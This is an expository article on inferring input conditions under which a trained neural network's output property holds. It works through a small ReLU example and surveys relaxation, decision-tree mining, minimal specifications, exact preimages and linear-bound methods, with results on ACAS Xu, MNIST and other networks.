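# Inferring the input conditions under which a neural network property holds

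## What an inferred input condition is

An inferred input condition is a condition on a trained neural network's inputs that guarantees a stated property of its output. Nobody wrote the condition down beforehand, so engineers have to work it out from the trained network or the system around it. For a network that classifies handwritten digits, the output property might be "the top class is 5", and the condition would describe a set of images for which the top class is always 5. Inferring such conditions is part of formal verification, the branch of computer science that uses mathematical proofs to show that a system behaves as it should.

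*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes the usual verification procedure. A verifier takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to prove, then returns yes or no, typically with a counterexample if the answer is no. For a trained network, the model of the system is available because every weight is known. The property is harder to specify. An example is "if the image shows a runway, the network's estimate of the aircraft's position is correct to within one metre". The second half is an inequality between numbers, but nobody knows how to write the first half as a formula over pixel brightness values that covers runways at noon, at dusk and in rain. This is why engineers train a network for the job.

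Seshia and his co-authors raise the same problem for a module that distinguishes humans from other objects. They suggest that engineers specify the whole system rather than try to specify such a component exactly, for example by requiring a vehicle to keep a minimum distance from every object. For the component, engineers would settle for a "likely specification" mined from its behaviour. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, attribute the problem to the fact that networks learn from examples, often without any high-level requirement, whereas designers of traditional safety-critical software commonly start from one.

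### A network small enough to solve by hand

A feed-forward network passes a list of numbers through a sequence of layers. Each neuron in a layer multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by fixed weights, adds a fixed constant (the bias) and applies a non-linear function to the sum. In a ReLU network that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A neuron is *on* when its output is greater than zero and *off* when its output is zero. Once we fix which neurons are on and which are off, the network is linear, because an off neuron outputs zero and an on neuron passes its sum through unchanged. A ReLU network is therefore made up of linear functions, each valid on its own flat-sided region of the input space.

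Gopinath and colleagues illustrate their definitions on a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, two outputs and no biases:

- first hidden layer: a = ReLU(x1 − x2) and b = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- second hidden layer: c = ReLU(0.5a − 0.2b) and d = ReLU(−0.5a + 0.1b)
- outputs: y1 = c − d and y2 = d − c

The network predicts the class with the larger output. On the input (1, −1), the first layer gives a = 2 and b = 0, the second gives c = 1 and d = 0, and the outputs are 1 and −1, so the network predicts class 1. On (4, 3), the values are a = 1, b = 7, c = 0 and d = 0.2, and the network predicts class 2.

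To find the inputs for which y1 > y2, we can work backwards from the outputs. The output y1 exceeds y2 exactly when c > d. Neuron c is on only if a > 0.4b, and neuron d is on only if a < 0.2b. Since b is never negative, the two cannot both be on, so c > d exactly when a > 0.4b. The remaining layer gives two cases. Where x1 + x2 ≤ 0, b is zero, so a must be positive, which means x1 > x2. Where x1 + x2 > 0, the condition becomes x1 − x2 > 0.4(x1 + x2), which simplifies to 3x1 > 7x2.

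Four neurons allow sixteen combinations of on and off, but only six ever occur. The table lists those six, with the area each covers in the square where both inputs lie between −1 and 1 (total area 4).

| Neurons that are on | Inputs | Larger output | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, c | x1 > x2 and x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | y1 | 1 |
| a, b, c | x1 + x2 > 0 and 3x1 > 7x2 | y1 | 5/7 |
| a, b | x1 + x2 > 0, 3x1 ≤ 7x2 and 2x1 ≥ 3x2 | tie | 5/42 |
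| a, b, d | x1 > x2 and 2x1 < 3x2 | y2 | 1/6 |
| b, d | x1 ≤ x2 and x1 + x2 > 0 | y2 | 1 |
| none | x1 ≤ x2 and x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | tie | 1 |

The top two rows contain the inputs with y1 > y2, which cover an area of 12/7, or about 43% of the square. The two pieces happen to form a single wedge, which one can write as "x1 > x2 and 3x1 > 7x2" without mentioning the split.

Both outputs are exactly zero on more than a quarter of the square, so an input outside the wedge may be a tie rather than a member of class 2. Changing the property from y1 > y2 to y1 ≥ y2 would include these ties and increase the set's area from 12/7 to 17/6.

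### Sufficient, necessary and weakest

The *postcondition* is the property we want the output to have, which here is y1 > y2. A *precondition* is a condition on the input, or on values inside the network, that is claimed to imply the postcondition. If F is the network, the claim is that for all x, if Pre(x) then Post(F(x)). A precondition is *sufficient* if this claim is true. A condition is *necessary* if every input whose output meets the postcondition satisfies it.

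The example has conditions of both kinds. "Neuron a is on and neuron b is off", which amounts to x1 > x2 and x1 + x2 ≤ 0, is sufficient for class 1 because it covers exactly the inputs in the first row of the table. It isn't necessary, since the input (1, 0) also gives class 1 with both neurons on. The inequality x1 > x2 on its own is necessary, since no input reaches class 1 without it, but it isn't sufficient, since the input (4, 3) satisfies it and gives class 2. A safety argument needs a sufficient condition, because a condition that is only necessary can rule inputs out but can't guarantee that the property holds for any input.

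The *weakest precondition* is both sufficient and necessary. The term comes from Dijkstra's *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs* (1975), which contrasts it with the preconditions Tony Hoare had introduced a few years earlier, which only had to be sufficient. Suppose a program consists of the single assignment "m := x", and the postcondition says that m is the larger of x and y. Replacing m with x in the postcondition and simplifying gives x ≥ y. This is the weakest precondition because the assignment is correct in exactly those cases. For two statements in sequence, Dijkstra computes the weakest precondition of the second and uses it as the postcondition of the first. The derivation above did the same with layers instead of statements.

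Dijkstra's definition also requires the program to terminate. A feed-forward network always does, so its weakest precondition is the set of all inputs whose output satisfies the postcondition, which mathematicians call the *preimage*. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*, define it this way within a chosen region of inputs, and point out that other methods may return only part of it, known as an *under-approximation*. Any input in the under-approximation is safe to accept, but an input outside it may or may not be.

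Inferred conditions are usually under-approximations because each ReLU can double the number of cases. One of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Gopinath and colleagues study has 300 neurons, so there are up to 2^300 combinations. Most of these may never occur, but there are too many to check one by one. The usual alternative is to use an *activation pattern*, which lists some neurons with the state or value range each must have and leaves the others free. If the pattern also fixes every neuron that feeds into a listed one, back to the first layer, the matching inputs form a convex set (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points). A pattern of this kind that implies the postcondition, such as "a on, b off", is an *input property*. A *layer property*, such as "c on, d off", constrains a single inner layer and in general corresponds to a union of convex pieces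 in the input space.

Two measures describe the size of a condition. Its *support* is the number of inputs that satisfy it, or their total probability. Its *coverage* is the share of the preimage that satisfies it. With inputs spread evenly over the square, "a on, b off" has a support of one quarter and a coverage of 7/12, or about 58%.

In a sense, the weakest precondition of any network is already available, because we can run the network on an input and check whether the postcondition holds. Gopinath and colleagues set this answer aside as uninteresting. They want a concise mathematical description that groups inputs together, and requiring conciseness makes the problem hard.

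A precondition can be a sound statement about the network even when the output it guarantees is wrong. The preimage of "the top class is 5" is the set of images the network labels 5, whatever they depict. In one experiment, Gopinath and colleagues took an image of a 1 that their network labels 2 and computed a region around it in which the network makes the same mistake. A postcondition that requires the output to be correct needs the true label of each input, which exists for a labelled dataset but not as a formula over all possible images.

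### From the network outward and from the system inward

One way to infer an input condition is to take a trained network, fix a postcondition and find which inputs lead to it. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a tool that works this way. The user supplies the postcondition, which is typically simple, and the tool proposes preconditions by learning decision trees over recorded neuron values.

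One can also start from the safety of the whole system and work inward. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) consider an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway using a camera and a perception network, which estimates the aircraft's position from images. They leave out the camera and the network, analyse the controller and the aircraft's motion, and derive the weakest assumption on the network's estimates under which the aircraft stays on the taxiway. A further question is in what light, weather or other environmental conditions the network produces such estimates.

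Neither direction is enough alone. Working outward, the engineer has to choose the postcondition, and a proof that the top class is 5 throughout some region may have no bearing on safety. Working inward yields a requirement that does bear on safety, but it applies to the network's output rather than to the pixels. Ideally, the inward analysis would supply the postcondition for the outward one. For the taxiing aircraft, Păsăreanu and colleagues judge it infeasible to check formally that the camera and network together meet the requirement, and they propose monitoring the estimates during operation instead.

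### Ancestors in software verification

Missing specifications were a problem for ordinary programs long before they were one for neural networks. A checker such as ESC/Java, which examines Java programs one routine at a time, needs a precondition and a postcondition for each routine. *Houdini, an Annotation Assistant for ESC/Java* (Flanagan and Leino, 2000) calls programmers' reluctance to write these the major obstacle to the checker's adoption. The Houdini tool guesses many candidate annotations from simple templates (this argument is not null, this integer is at least zero), runs the checker, deletes every candidate that the checker refutes, and repeats until the checker refutes none. The remaining annotations are the largest subset of the guesses that the checker accepts. On an 11,000-line email client, adding them reduced the checker's warnings from 1,250 to 545.

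Houdini generates its guesses from the program text. Daikon, which Ernst, Perkins and colleagues (2007) describe in *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants*, instead runs the program, records the values of its variables and reports properties that held in every run. Such a property may fail on inputs that were not tested. In their example, a small class that implements a stack, Daikon reported that no element on the stack is ever null, but this held only because the test suite never pushed a null. They therefore recommend using a static checker to verify the reported properties. In their experiments with ESC/Java, over 95% of those properties were provable. Similarly, a condition learned from recorded neuron activations may hold only for the recorded inputs unless a solver verifies it.

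The inward direction has a separate precedent in *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification* (2002). In it, Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer objected to checking a component against every environment, since it only has to work in some of them. Their algorithm determines whether the component is safe in all environments, in none, or in exactly those that satisfy an assumption the algorithm generates. It treats a state as an error if the component could reach a violation from there through internal moves that no environment can block. In their example, a component writes to a shared variable while holding a lock, and the generated assumption is that anything else accessing the variable must hold the lock too. Păsăreanu and colleagues adapted this algorithm for the taxiing aircraft.

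Applying these ideas to networks raises different difficulties. Gopinath and colleagues observe that the programs in this literature tend to be small but full of awkward constructs such as loops and pointers, while networks have a simpler structure but can be enormous. Conditions inferred for networks can also be harder to read. Daikon's output for the stack includes "capacity >= 0", which any programmer understands at a glance because the variable has a meaningful name. A list of inequalities over 784 pixels, or over neurons 2, 7 and 4 of some inner layer, has no meaningful names to help the reader.

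### Three tests for a condition

Seshia and colleagues ask a good deal of the assumptions that a system makes about its environment. The system must be able to monitor them efficiently while it runs; a human operator may need to understand them; and ideally they are the weakest that suffice, although the other demands may force engineers to settle for something stronger. Much the same demands apply to every condition discussed from here on, whichever direction it comes from:

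- **Readability.** Can a person read the condition and tell what sort of input it describes?
- **Checkability.** Can a decision procedure, a solver that either proves a statement for all inputs in a set or returns a counterexample, prove that the condition implies the postcondition? And can a device in operation recognise whether the input in front of it satisfies the condition? A condition may pass one half of this test and fail the other.
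- **Completeness.** How much of the preimage, or of the range of safe behaviour, does the condition leave out?

"a on, b off" works well on the toy network, though it misses 5/12 of the preimage. It consists of two inequalities that one can draw on paper, its proof takes a few lines, and checking whether an input satisfies it takes one addition and one subtraction.

On large networks, meeting one test tends to make another harder to meet. The complete record of which neurons are on or off for a single image, combined with the postcondition, always gives a sound input property, but Gopinath and colleagues warn that perhaps only that image and a few near-copies satisfy it. The condition "run the network and see" covers every input for which the property holds but doesn't help a reader understand which inputs those are. "The image shows a runway" is readable and would cover most of what an airport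 operator cares about, but a solver cannot use it until somebody expresses it in terms of pixels or neurons.

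## Learning conditions from neuron activations

Gopinath and colleagues build preconditions from the on/off states of neurons, which they compare to the branches of an ordinary program. A list of the branches a program takes describes a group of inputs that it handles the same way, and a list of neuron states does the same for a ReLU network. The difficulty is choosing few enough neurons that many inputs satisfy the precondition, but enough to guarantee the postcondition.

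Their 2019 paper gives two procedures for choosing which neurons to constrain. *Iterative relaxation* starts by fixing every neuron to its state on one input, then removes as many of these constraints as it can while a solver can still prove the postcondition. *Decision-tree mining* compares neuron states across many inputs and picks neurons that separate the inputs satisfying the postcondition from the rest. Mining takes much less computation than relaxation, which needs many solver calls, but only relaxation produces conditions that are already proved. Mined conditions are candidates that still need a proof.

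### Relaxing the pattern of a single input

Iterative relaxation takes a trained ReLU network, a postcondition and one input whose output satisfies the postcondition. The postcondition must be convex in the outputs, as "y1 > y2" and "the top class is 5" both are. Running the network on the input gives its *activation signature*, which records the state of every neuron. The procedure then has three steps:

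1. Ask the solver whether the signature alone implies the postcondition. If there is a counterexample, stop and return the signature combined with the postcondition, which is a convex condition because the network is linear on those inputs.
2. Otherwise, free all the neurons in the last hidden layer and ask again. If the proof still holds, free the layer before it, and so on until the solver finds a counterexample. The layer just freed is the *critical layer*.
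3. Restore the states in the critical layer, then free its neurons one at a time. Leave a neuron free if the proof still holds without it, and restore it if not.

In the two-input network from the previous section, the input (1, −1) has the signature "a on, b off, c on, d off", which implies class 1. Dropping the conditions on c and d leaves "a on, b off", which still implies class 1. Dropping the conditions on a and b as well leaves no condition, and (4, 3) is a counterexample, so the first hidden layer is critical. The solver then tries "b off" and "a on" separately. "b off" fails at (−1, 0), where both outputs are zero, and "a on" fails at (4, 3). Both conditions are needed, so the result is "a on, b off", which means x1 − x2 > 0 and x1 + x2 ≤ 0.

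This run takes five solver calls. Gopinath and colleagues show that the procedure needs at most n + m calls, where n is the number of layers and m is the number of neurons in the widest layer. A network with six hidden layers of 50 neurons each would need fewer than 60 calls, a tiny fraction of the number needed to check every pattern.

The procedure saves work by accepting a *minimal* pattern, one that stops working if we free any more of its neurons, instead of searching for the weakest. The pattern it finds depends on the starting input. If we start from (1, 0), a, b and c are on and d is off. Freeing c and d now lets in (4, 3), so the second hidden layer is critical. We must keep c fixed, because (2, 1) has a and b on and d off but gives a tie. We can free d, because it is always off when c is on. The procedure returns "a, b and c on", which is x1 + x2 > 0 and 3x1 > 7x2.

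Together, the two runs recover the entire preimage of class 1. Gopinath and colleagues acknowledge that collecting every piece may take too much computation on a large network, but argue that even a few pieces are useful.

### Convex patterns and unions of them

Both of these patterns are input properties, so the inputs that match each one form a convex set. Gopinath and colleagues prove convexity by induction from the first layer upward for every *closed* pattern, meaning one that also fixes all the neurons feeding into those it lists.

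A neuron in the first layer is on where its weighted sum of the inputs is positive and off elsewhere, so fixing its state adds one linear inequality on the input. The same holds for a neuron in a later layer if the pattern fixes the state of every neuron that feeds into it. Each of those neurons then contributes either zero or its own weighted sum, which is linear in the input by induction, so the later neuron's weighted sum is also linear in the input. Each inequality restricts the input to a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. The inputs that satisfy the whole pattern form an intersection of half-spaces, which is convex.

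For example, in the pattern "a, b and c on", the condition "c on" becomes the single inequality 3x1 > 7x2 only because a and b are also on.

A layer property does not fix the states of earlier neurons, so there is no single substitution to make. Instead, we can extend it with every combination of states for the neurons that feed into it. Each extended pattern is closed and therefore convex, and the layer property is their union. "c on" has four extensions, two of which no input satisfies. The other two are the pieces that relaxation found from (1, −1) and (1, 0), so "c on" by itself is the weakest precondition for class 1.

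Here the union is convex, but unions of convex sets often aren't. For example, (2, 1) and (−1, 0) both satisfy the layer pattern "c off, d off", which guarantees a tie. The point halfway between them, (0.5, 0.5), turns d on and belongs to class 2.

Layer properties therefore cover larger sets of inputs, but those sets lack a simple shape. Gopinath and colleagues want them to group inputs that look different but the network treats alike, such as images of the same digit in different handwriting.

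### Mining patterns with decision trees

Mining a layer property starts with a dataset, a postcondition and a choice of layer. We run the network on every input and record two things: the state of each neuron in the layer, and whether the output satisfies the postcondition. Gopinath and colleagues illustrate this on the same small network with five inputs, the first hidden layer and the postcondition y1 > y2:

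| Input (x1, x2) | Neuron a | Neuron b | y1 > y2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | on | off | yes |
| (1, 0) | on | on | yes |
| (0, 1) | off | on | no |
| (4, 3) | on | on | no |
| (1, −1) | on | off | yes |

A decision tree sorts the rows by testing one neuron at a time. Suppose it tests *a* first. The one row with *a* off is a "no". The four rows with *a* on are mixed, so the tree tests *b* next. Of these four, the two with *b* off are both "yes". The two with *b* on are a "yes" and a "no", and the tree has no neurons left to test.

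Each path from the top of the tree to a leaf is a pattern. The procedure keeps the *pure* "yes" paths, those on which every recorded input satisfies the postcondition. The only one here is "a on, b off", which relaxation also found from (1, −1). The procedure then ranks the patterns it kept by support and calls the solver once for each, unless a proof fails and more calls are needed. If the postcondition specifies a class, the tree can predict the class instead of "yes" or "no", so a single tree supplies patterns for every class.

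Purity on the data does not guarantee sufficiency, even in this small example. If the tree had tested b first, it would have stopped at the two rows with b off, since both are "yes", and returned "b off" alone. That pattern fails at (−1, 0), and it is wrong on half of the area it covers in the square where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. Tree-learning algorithms choose the test that leaves the least mixed groups, and by the usual measures of mixing, b is the better first test for these five rows.

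Recording the second hidden layer instead lets a decision tree separate the rows with one split on c, which is on for all three "yes" rows and off for both "no" rows. A split on d works equally well, because d is off for every "yes" and on for every "no". "c on" is the weakest precondition for y1 > y2, whereas "d off" also admits every tie and is the weakest precondition for y1 ≥ y2. None of the five inputs is a tie, so the dataset cannot distinguish the two conditions unless a tie such as (−1, 0) is added.

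### What the procedures found

Gopinath and colleagues tried mining on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that consists of 45 neural networks. Each network uses the distance, direction, heading and speeds of the two aircraft to score five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The researchers recorded the activations of one network, which has six hidden layers of 50 neurons each, on 384,221 inputs. Learning took about 45 seconds per layer. The table gives the support of the largest pattern they found for each advisory in layers 1 to 5.

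| Advisory | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 32,384 | 51,709 | 26,134 | 25,489 | about 109,000 |
| Weak left | 265 | 497 | 210 | 732 | 120 |
| Weak right | 148 | 571 | 134 | 745 | 1,324 |
| Strong left | 311 | 1,262 | 945 | 1,424 | 2,097 |
| Strong right | 437 | 1,410 | 552 | 2,138 | 2,133 |

One pattern in layer 5 covers more than a quarter of the dataset, but it is for the advisory that tells the aircraft to do nothing. There are many more patterns for turning, and each covers far fewer inputs. In layer 4, the decision tree produced 1,185 patterns for weak left, which together cover 7,338 inputs, or about six each. A safety engineer probably cares most about the turns, and for turns the method returns something closer to a list of cases than to a general condition.

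The large pattern in layer 5 also shows that one layer property can cover many input properties. Gopinath and colleagues took 5,532 of the inputs that satisfy it and extracted the states of the neurons in the earlier layers as well. This split the pattern into 3,600 input properties, each containing about one and a half of those inputs on average.

They also applied both procedures to MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. The network was small, with ten layers of ten neurons, so that their solver, Reluplex, could handle it. Relaxation produced 22 input properties with supports from 1 to 3,904. The property with the largest support, for the digit 6, fixes every neuron in the first layer and one in the second. One property for the digit 9 fixes neurons in all ten layers, and only one training image satisfies it. Half of the 22 properties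 have a support of 19 images or fewer.

Six of the eight layer properties listed for the same network have supports between 3,075 and 5,333, a large share of the roughly 6,000 training images of any one digit. The other two, for the digits 0 and 1, have reported supports of 19,962 and 18,735. These two figures are doubtful because each is about a third of the training set, far more images than a reasonably accurate network would assign to one digit.

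### Choosing the layer, the states and the data

The 2025 tool *Prophecy* provides a mining pipeline that users can run without editing code. The user supplies a trained model, a dataset and a way to label each input. The tool records the activations, fits a tree with the scikit-learn library, and extracts the pure paths. It stores each path as a rule that lists the neurons, the condition on each neuron and the support. Other modules measure how well the rules perform on separate data and pass them to the Marabou solver.

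The labels determine what the rules predict. They can be the classes the model predicts, as before, or they can record whether each prediction was correct. Users can also supply their own labels. For a model that predicts the noise from an aerofoil, Gopinath and colleagues labelled each input by whether the prediction differed from the true value by no more than 0.192, the model's average error in training. Mining needs only a yes-or-no label for each recorded input, so the postcondition can depend on the true answer.

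Gopinath and colleagues recommend fully connected layers close to the output, because these tend to hold the logic behind a model's decisions. But they also warn in their 2019 paper that a layer too near the output gives uninteresting properties. For example, one rule from the newer tool guarantees that an MNIST network outputs the digit 5, with a support of 4,332 images. The rule constrains the ten neurons of the last layer, placing a lower limit on neuron 5 and an upper limit on each of the other nine. This roughly means that the score for 5 is high and the other scores are not, which is nearly the postcondition itself.

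The position of the layer also affects how much computation the rules can save. In the 2019 paper, Gopinath and colleagues used patterns from the middle of a larger MNIST network as shortcuts. When an image matched a pattern, they returned the pattern's class and skipped the remaining layers. Patterns from a layer of 4,608 neurons cut the running time by 22% and lowered accuracy from 99.43% to 99.03%. Patterns from a layer nearer the output saved less time but reduced accuracy less. The researchers selected these patterns by testing them on 5,000 validation images and did not try to prove them.

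The 2019 procedure records only whether each neuron is on or off. The newer tool can also use thresholds on a neuron's value, such as "neuron 5 is above 2,202.6". In the toy example, the inputs (1, 0) and (4, 3) both turn a and b on, so the on/off states in the first layer can't separate them, but a threshold on b can, because b equals 1 on the first input and 7 on the second.

A threshold on one neuron, however, can only give a horizontal or vertical boundary when we plot a against b, and the true boundary of class 1, a = 0.4b, is sloped. A rule such as "a > 1 and b ≤ 2.5" is sound but covers just one rectangle inside the true region, and covering the rest takes more and more rectangles. Gopinath and colleagues mention conditions on combinations of neurons as a possible extension. One such condition, a − 0.4b > 0, would describe the whole region.

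A tree can only learn to separate recorded inputs, and the more neurons it can choose from, the easier it is to find a split that is pure by accident. Gopinath and colleagues had this problem with CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images to captions. They tried to learn when CLIP correctly tells cars from trucks, using one internal layer with 263,168 activations per image. They had 497 images, and the supports they report imply that they trained on about 350 of them. The rules were pure on the training images, but on the remaining images, the rule for a correct answer was right 67% of the time, no better than guessing "correct" for every image.

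### One pattern for a whole class

A decision tree usually splits a class over many patterns. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le et al., 2022) instead looks for a single pattern, spread over all the layers, that most inputs of a class share. The paper responds to a limitation of the usual specification for image classifiers, which requires the same class for every image whose pixels are all within some distance ε of those in a reference image. The largest ε in an annual verification competition in 2021 was 0.05, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Any two MNIST images of the same digit differ by more than that in at least one pixel, so a proof for this range around a training image applies to no other real image of that digit.

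For each digit, their mining method runs the network on all the training images of that digit and simply counts how often each neuron is on. The pattern lists a neuron as on or off if it is in that state for at least a share δ of the images, and leaves all other neurons free. Unlike the decision tree, this procedure uses no images of other digits, so only the later check determines whether the pattern excludes them.

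Lowering δ makes the pattern stricter, which may seem backwards. With δ = 1, a neuron enters the pattern only if all the training images agree on its state. At 0.99, many more neurons qualify, and each can exclude up to 1% of the images. Geng and colleagues report how many of the 10,000 MNIST test images follow each pattern, and adding up their counts for the ten digits gives these totals:

| δ | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
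|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

The loosest patterns (δ = 1) cover almost everything, but they can't all be sufficient. For any pair of digits, Geng and colleagues could construct an input that follows both digits' patterns. The network gives such an input at most one top class, so at least one of the two patterns doesn't guarantee its digit. At δ = 0.99, they proved that no input follows two patterns. For the digit 1, they also used Marabou to prove that every input following the pattern has 1 as its top class.

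That pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, which is the 84% reported in the paper's abstract. The share is highest for the digit 1. It is 78% over all ten digits and 71% for the digit 8. These shares are still large for a condition of this kind, given that half of the input properties from the 2019 experiment fit at most 19 of 60,000 training images.

When a pattern alone isn't sufficient, Geng and colleagues combine it with a box around a reference image and require the right class only for inputs that satisfy both. They tested this on a 2,568-neuron network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, in seven cases where the box alone was known to contain a misclassified image. With δ = 0.9 and a box ten times as wide as the usual one, the combined condition passed the solver's check in three cases. But the solver checked only one wrong class per image, and a pattern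 at δ = 0.9 may exclude nearly all real images, as it does on MNIST.

### Removing neurons the proof does not need

Counting includes a neuron in the pattern when its state is common, even if the proof doesn't depend on it. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives three ways to remove neurons from this pattern.

*Coarsen* removes one neuron at a time from the pattern and puts it back if the proof fails. This is the last step of iterative relaxation applied to the whole network, and it takes roughly one solver call per neuron in the starting pattern. *StochCoarsen* removes a random selection of neurons at once. If the proof holds, it continues with the smaller pattern. If the proof fails, it puts the neurons back and draws another selection. It adjusts the selection size so that a little over a third of the attempts succeed.

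*OptAdvPrune* first alters training images slightly until the network misclassifies them. A sufficient pattern must exclude every altered image, and a neuron can exclude an image only if its state on that image differs from its state in the pattern. The method therefore keeps every neuron that differs on at least one altered image and leaves the rest unconstrained. It uses the solver only at the end, to check whether the remaining pattern is sufficient.

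The results for the digit 0, on an MNIST network with four layers of 256 neurons, show the trade-off between the methods:

| Method | Neurons in the pattern | Solver calls | Test images covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting (δ = 0.99) | 751 | 1 | 71.5% |
| Coarsen | 480 | 751 | 98.8% |
| StochCoarsen | 532 | 33 | 93.0% |
| OptAdvPrune | 618 | 15 | 81.3% |

On a smaller network that classifies breast tumours, Coarsen reduced one pattern from 102 neurons to 31 and raised its coverage of the test data from 81% to 95%.

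For these figures, Geng and colleagues accepted a pattern if it guaranteed the class either by itself or together with a box around a reference image. Only the first kind of proof would apply to every test image that follows the pattern. They gave the solver five minutes per call and kept any neuron whose check timed out, so a "minimal" pattern may still contain unnecessary neurons. The starting coverage is also lower than in the 2022 paper (70% instead of 84% for the digit 1), so comparing the methods with one another is safer than comparing them with the earlier results.

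They also estimate that Coarsen enlarged the region for the digit 0 by a factor of about 10^8. Because an image has 784 pixels, widening each pixel's range by only 2.4% would have the same effect.

ACAS Xu has few enough inputs that its regions can be drawn directly. Geng and colleagues took a two-dimensional slice through its input space, showing head-on encounters, and measured how much of the "weak left" region each condition covered. Boxes around three reference points covered 4% of it. A pattern learned from the same three points covered 11%, and one learned from inputs across the whole region covered 26%. Removing unnecessary neurons raised this to 32%. In this case, the choice of data made more difference than removing neurons.

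These patterns remain unproved for large networks. Geng and colleagues also applied OptAdvPrune to the 8,192 neurons in the fully connected layers of VGG-19, an image classifier too large for current solvers. Each pattern fitted about 40% of the training images of its class. As a substitute for a proof, they generated 100 misclassified variants of each correctly classified image that fitted the pattern for its class, and none of the variants fitted that pattern. But the attacks that produced these variants only tried to change the predicted class, so a harder test would be to search for misclassified images that also fit the pattern.

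## Computing conditions directly over the inputs

To tell whether an image follows an activation pattern, we have to run at least part of the network on it. Other methods express the condition as inequalities on the inputs themselves, such as "x1 is between 0.5 and 1, and 3x1 > 7x2". We can check a condition like this without the network, and when the inputs are quantities such as distance and speed, an engineer can understand what each inequality means. However, the computation needed to find the condition grows with the number of inputs as well as the number of neurons, so most of these methods suit networks with few inputs.

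### Exact preimages and why they are hard to compute

Sotoudeh and Thakur compute weakest preconditions exactly on two-dimensional slices of the input space. They divide each slice into polygons on which the network is a single linear function, and list each polygon with its function. The six regions of the two-input network are such a list. On each polygon, a postcondition such as y1 > y2 becomes a linear inequality on the inputs. Keeping the part of each polygon that satisfies its inequality gives the whole preimage.

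They used this to plot the advice of an ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network for every position of the other aircraft, with the remaining inputs held constant. The computation took seconds. The plot shows a band of positions behind and to the left of the aircraft where the network advises a weak left turn, towards the other aircraft. The plot varies only two of the network's five inputs, so it doesn't show what the network advises at other speeds and headings.

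Extending an exact method to all inputs quickly takes too much computation. Finding even one input that violates a property is NP-complete, which means a proposed answer is easy to check but nobody knows an efficient way to find one in general. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) prove that counting the inputs that violate the property is #P-complete. Problems in #P involve counting solutions, which can be much harder than determining whether one exists.

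The proof builds on an earlier one that translates a logical formula into a network. Each true/false assignment that satisfies the formula corresponds to exactly one violating input, so counting the violating inputs also counts the satisfying assignments, which is a standard #P-complete problem. The theorem assumes a finite set of inputs, such as all numbers with a fixed number of decimals. Given the preimage as a list of non-overlapping boxes, we could count its inputs by adding up the number in each box, so computing such a list is at least as hard as counting.

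Marzari and colleagues also give an exact counting algorithm. It uses a solver to check whether a box of inputs contains any that satisfy the property and any that violate it. If the box contains both, the algorithm halves it and repeats. On a small network with two inputs between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.01, it counts 8,951 violations among the 10,201 possible inputs. Where the boundary between satisfying and violating inputs slopes, the algorithm keeps halving the boxes that cross it almost down to single grid points. This makes the algorithm impractical even for moderately large networks.

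### Bounding the network by a linear function

*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) computes an approximate set of inputs, but still guarantees that every input in the set satisfies the property. The tool starts from a box of inputs and finds a linear function that is never greater than the network's output in that box. Wherever this lower bound is positive, the output must be positive too, so the inputs with a positive bound form an under-approximation of the preimage. The edge of this set is flat because the bound is linear.

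We can work this out by hand for the two-input network, with x1 from 0.5 to 1 and x2 from 0 to 0.5. The postcondition y1 > y2 holds exactly when c − d is positive, so we need a lower bound on c − d:

1. In this box, x1 − x2 and x1 + x2 are never negative, so a = x1 − x2 and b = x1 + x2 throughout.
2. The input to neuron c is then 0.3x1 − 0.7x2, which ranges from −0.2 to 0.3. The input to d is −0.4x1 + 0.6x2, which ranges from −0.4 to 0.1. Either neuron can be on or off.
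3. A ReLU's output is never less than its input, so c ≥ 0.3x1 − 0.7x2.
4. For an upper bound on d, we draw a straight line (the chord) between the two ends of the ReLU curve, from 0 at −0.4 to 0.1 at 0.1. The curve never rises above this line, so d ≤ −0.08x1 + 0.12x2 + 0.08.
5. Subtracting gives c − d ≥ 0.38x1 − 0.82x2 − 0.08.

The condition is therefore 0.38x1 − 0.82x2 > 0.08. It covers an area of 1/8, while the true preimage in the box, 3x1 > 7x2, covers 9/56. The coverage is 7/9, or about 78%.

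Step 3 could have used other lower bounds, because multiplying the input to c by any number α between 0 and 1 gives a valid one. In this box, α = 1 gives the largest region and α = 0 gives an empty one. PREMAP adjusts the α values by gradient descent to make the region as large as possible, estimating its volume from random points. A poor sample may lead to a smaller region, but every input in the region still satisfies the postcondition because every choice of α gives a valid bound.

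A postcondition can also consist of several linear inequalities that must all hold. In a network with four classes, "the top class is 1" requires three inequalities, one for each competing class. PREMAP computes a lower bound on the difference between class 1's score and each competing score, and keeps the inputs where all three bounds are positive. It can also use upper bounds, which give an over-approximation that contains the entire preimage. Belonging to this over-approximation is necessary for the postcondition to hold, but not sufficient.

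### Splitting the box

Linear bounds fit better on smaller regions, so PREMAP splits the box and bounds each part again. If we split our box at x2 = 0.25, coverage rises from 78% to about 90%. In the lower part, the input to d is always negative, so d is off and the bound gives the exact boundary 3x1 = 7x2. In the upper part, d can still be on, but its input has a narrower range, so the chord fits more closely. Splitting at x1 = 0.75 works about equally well.

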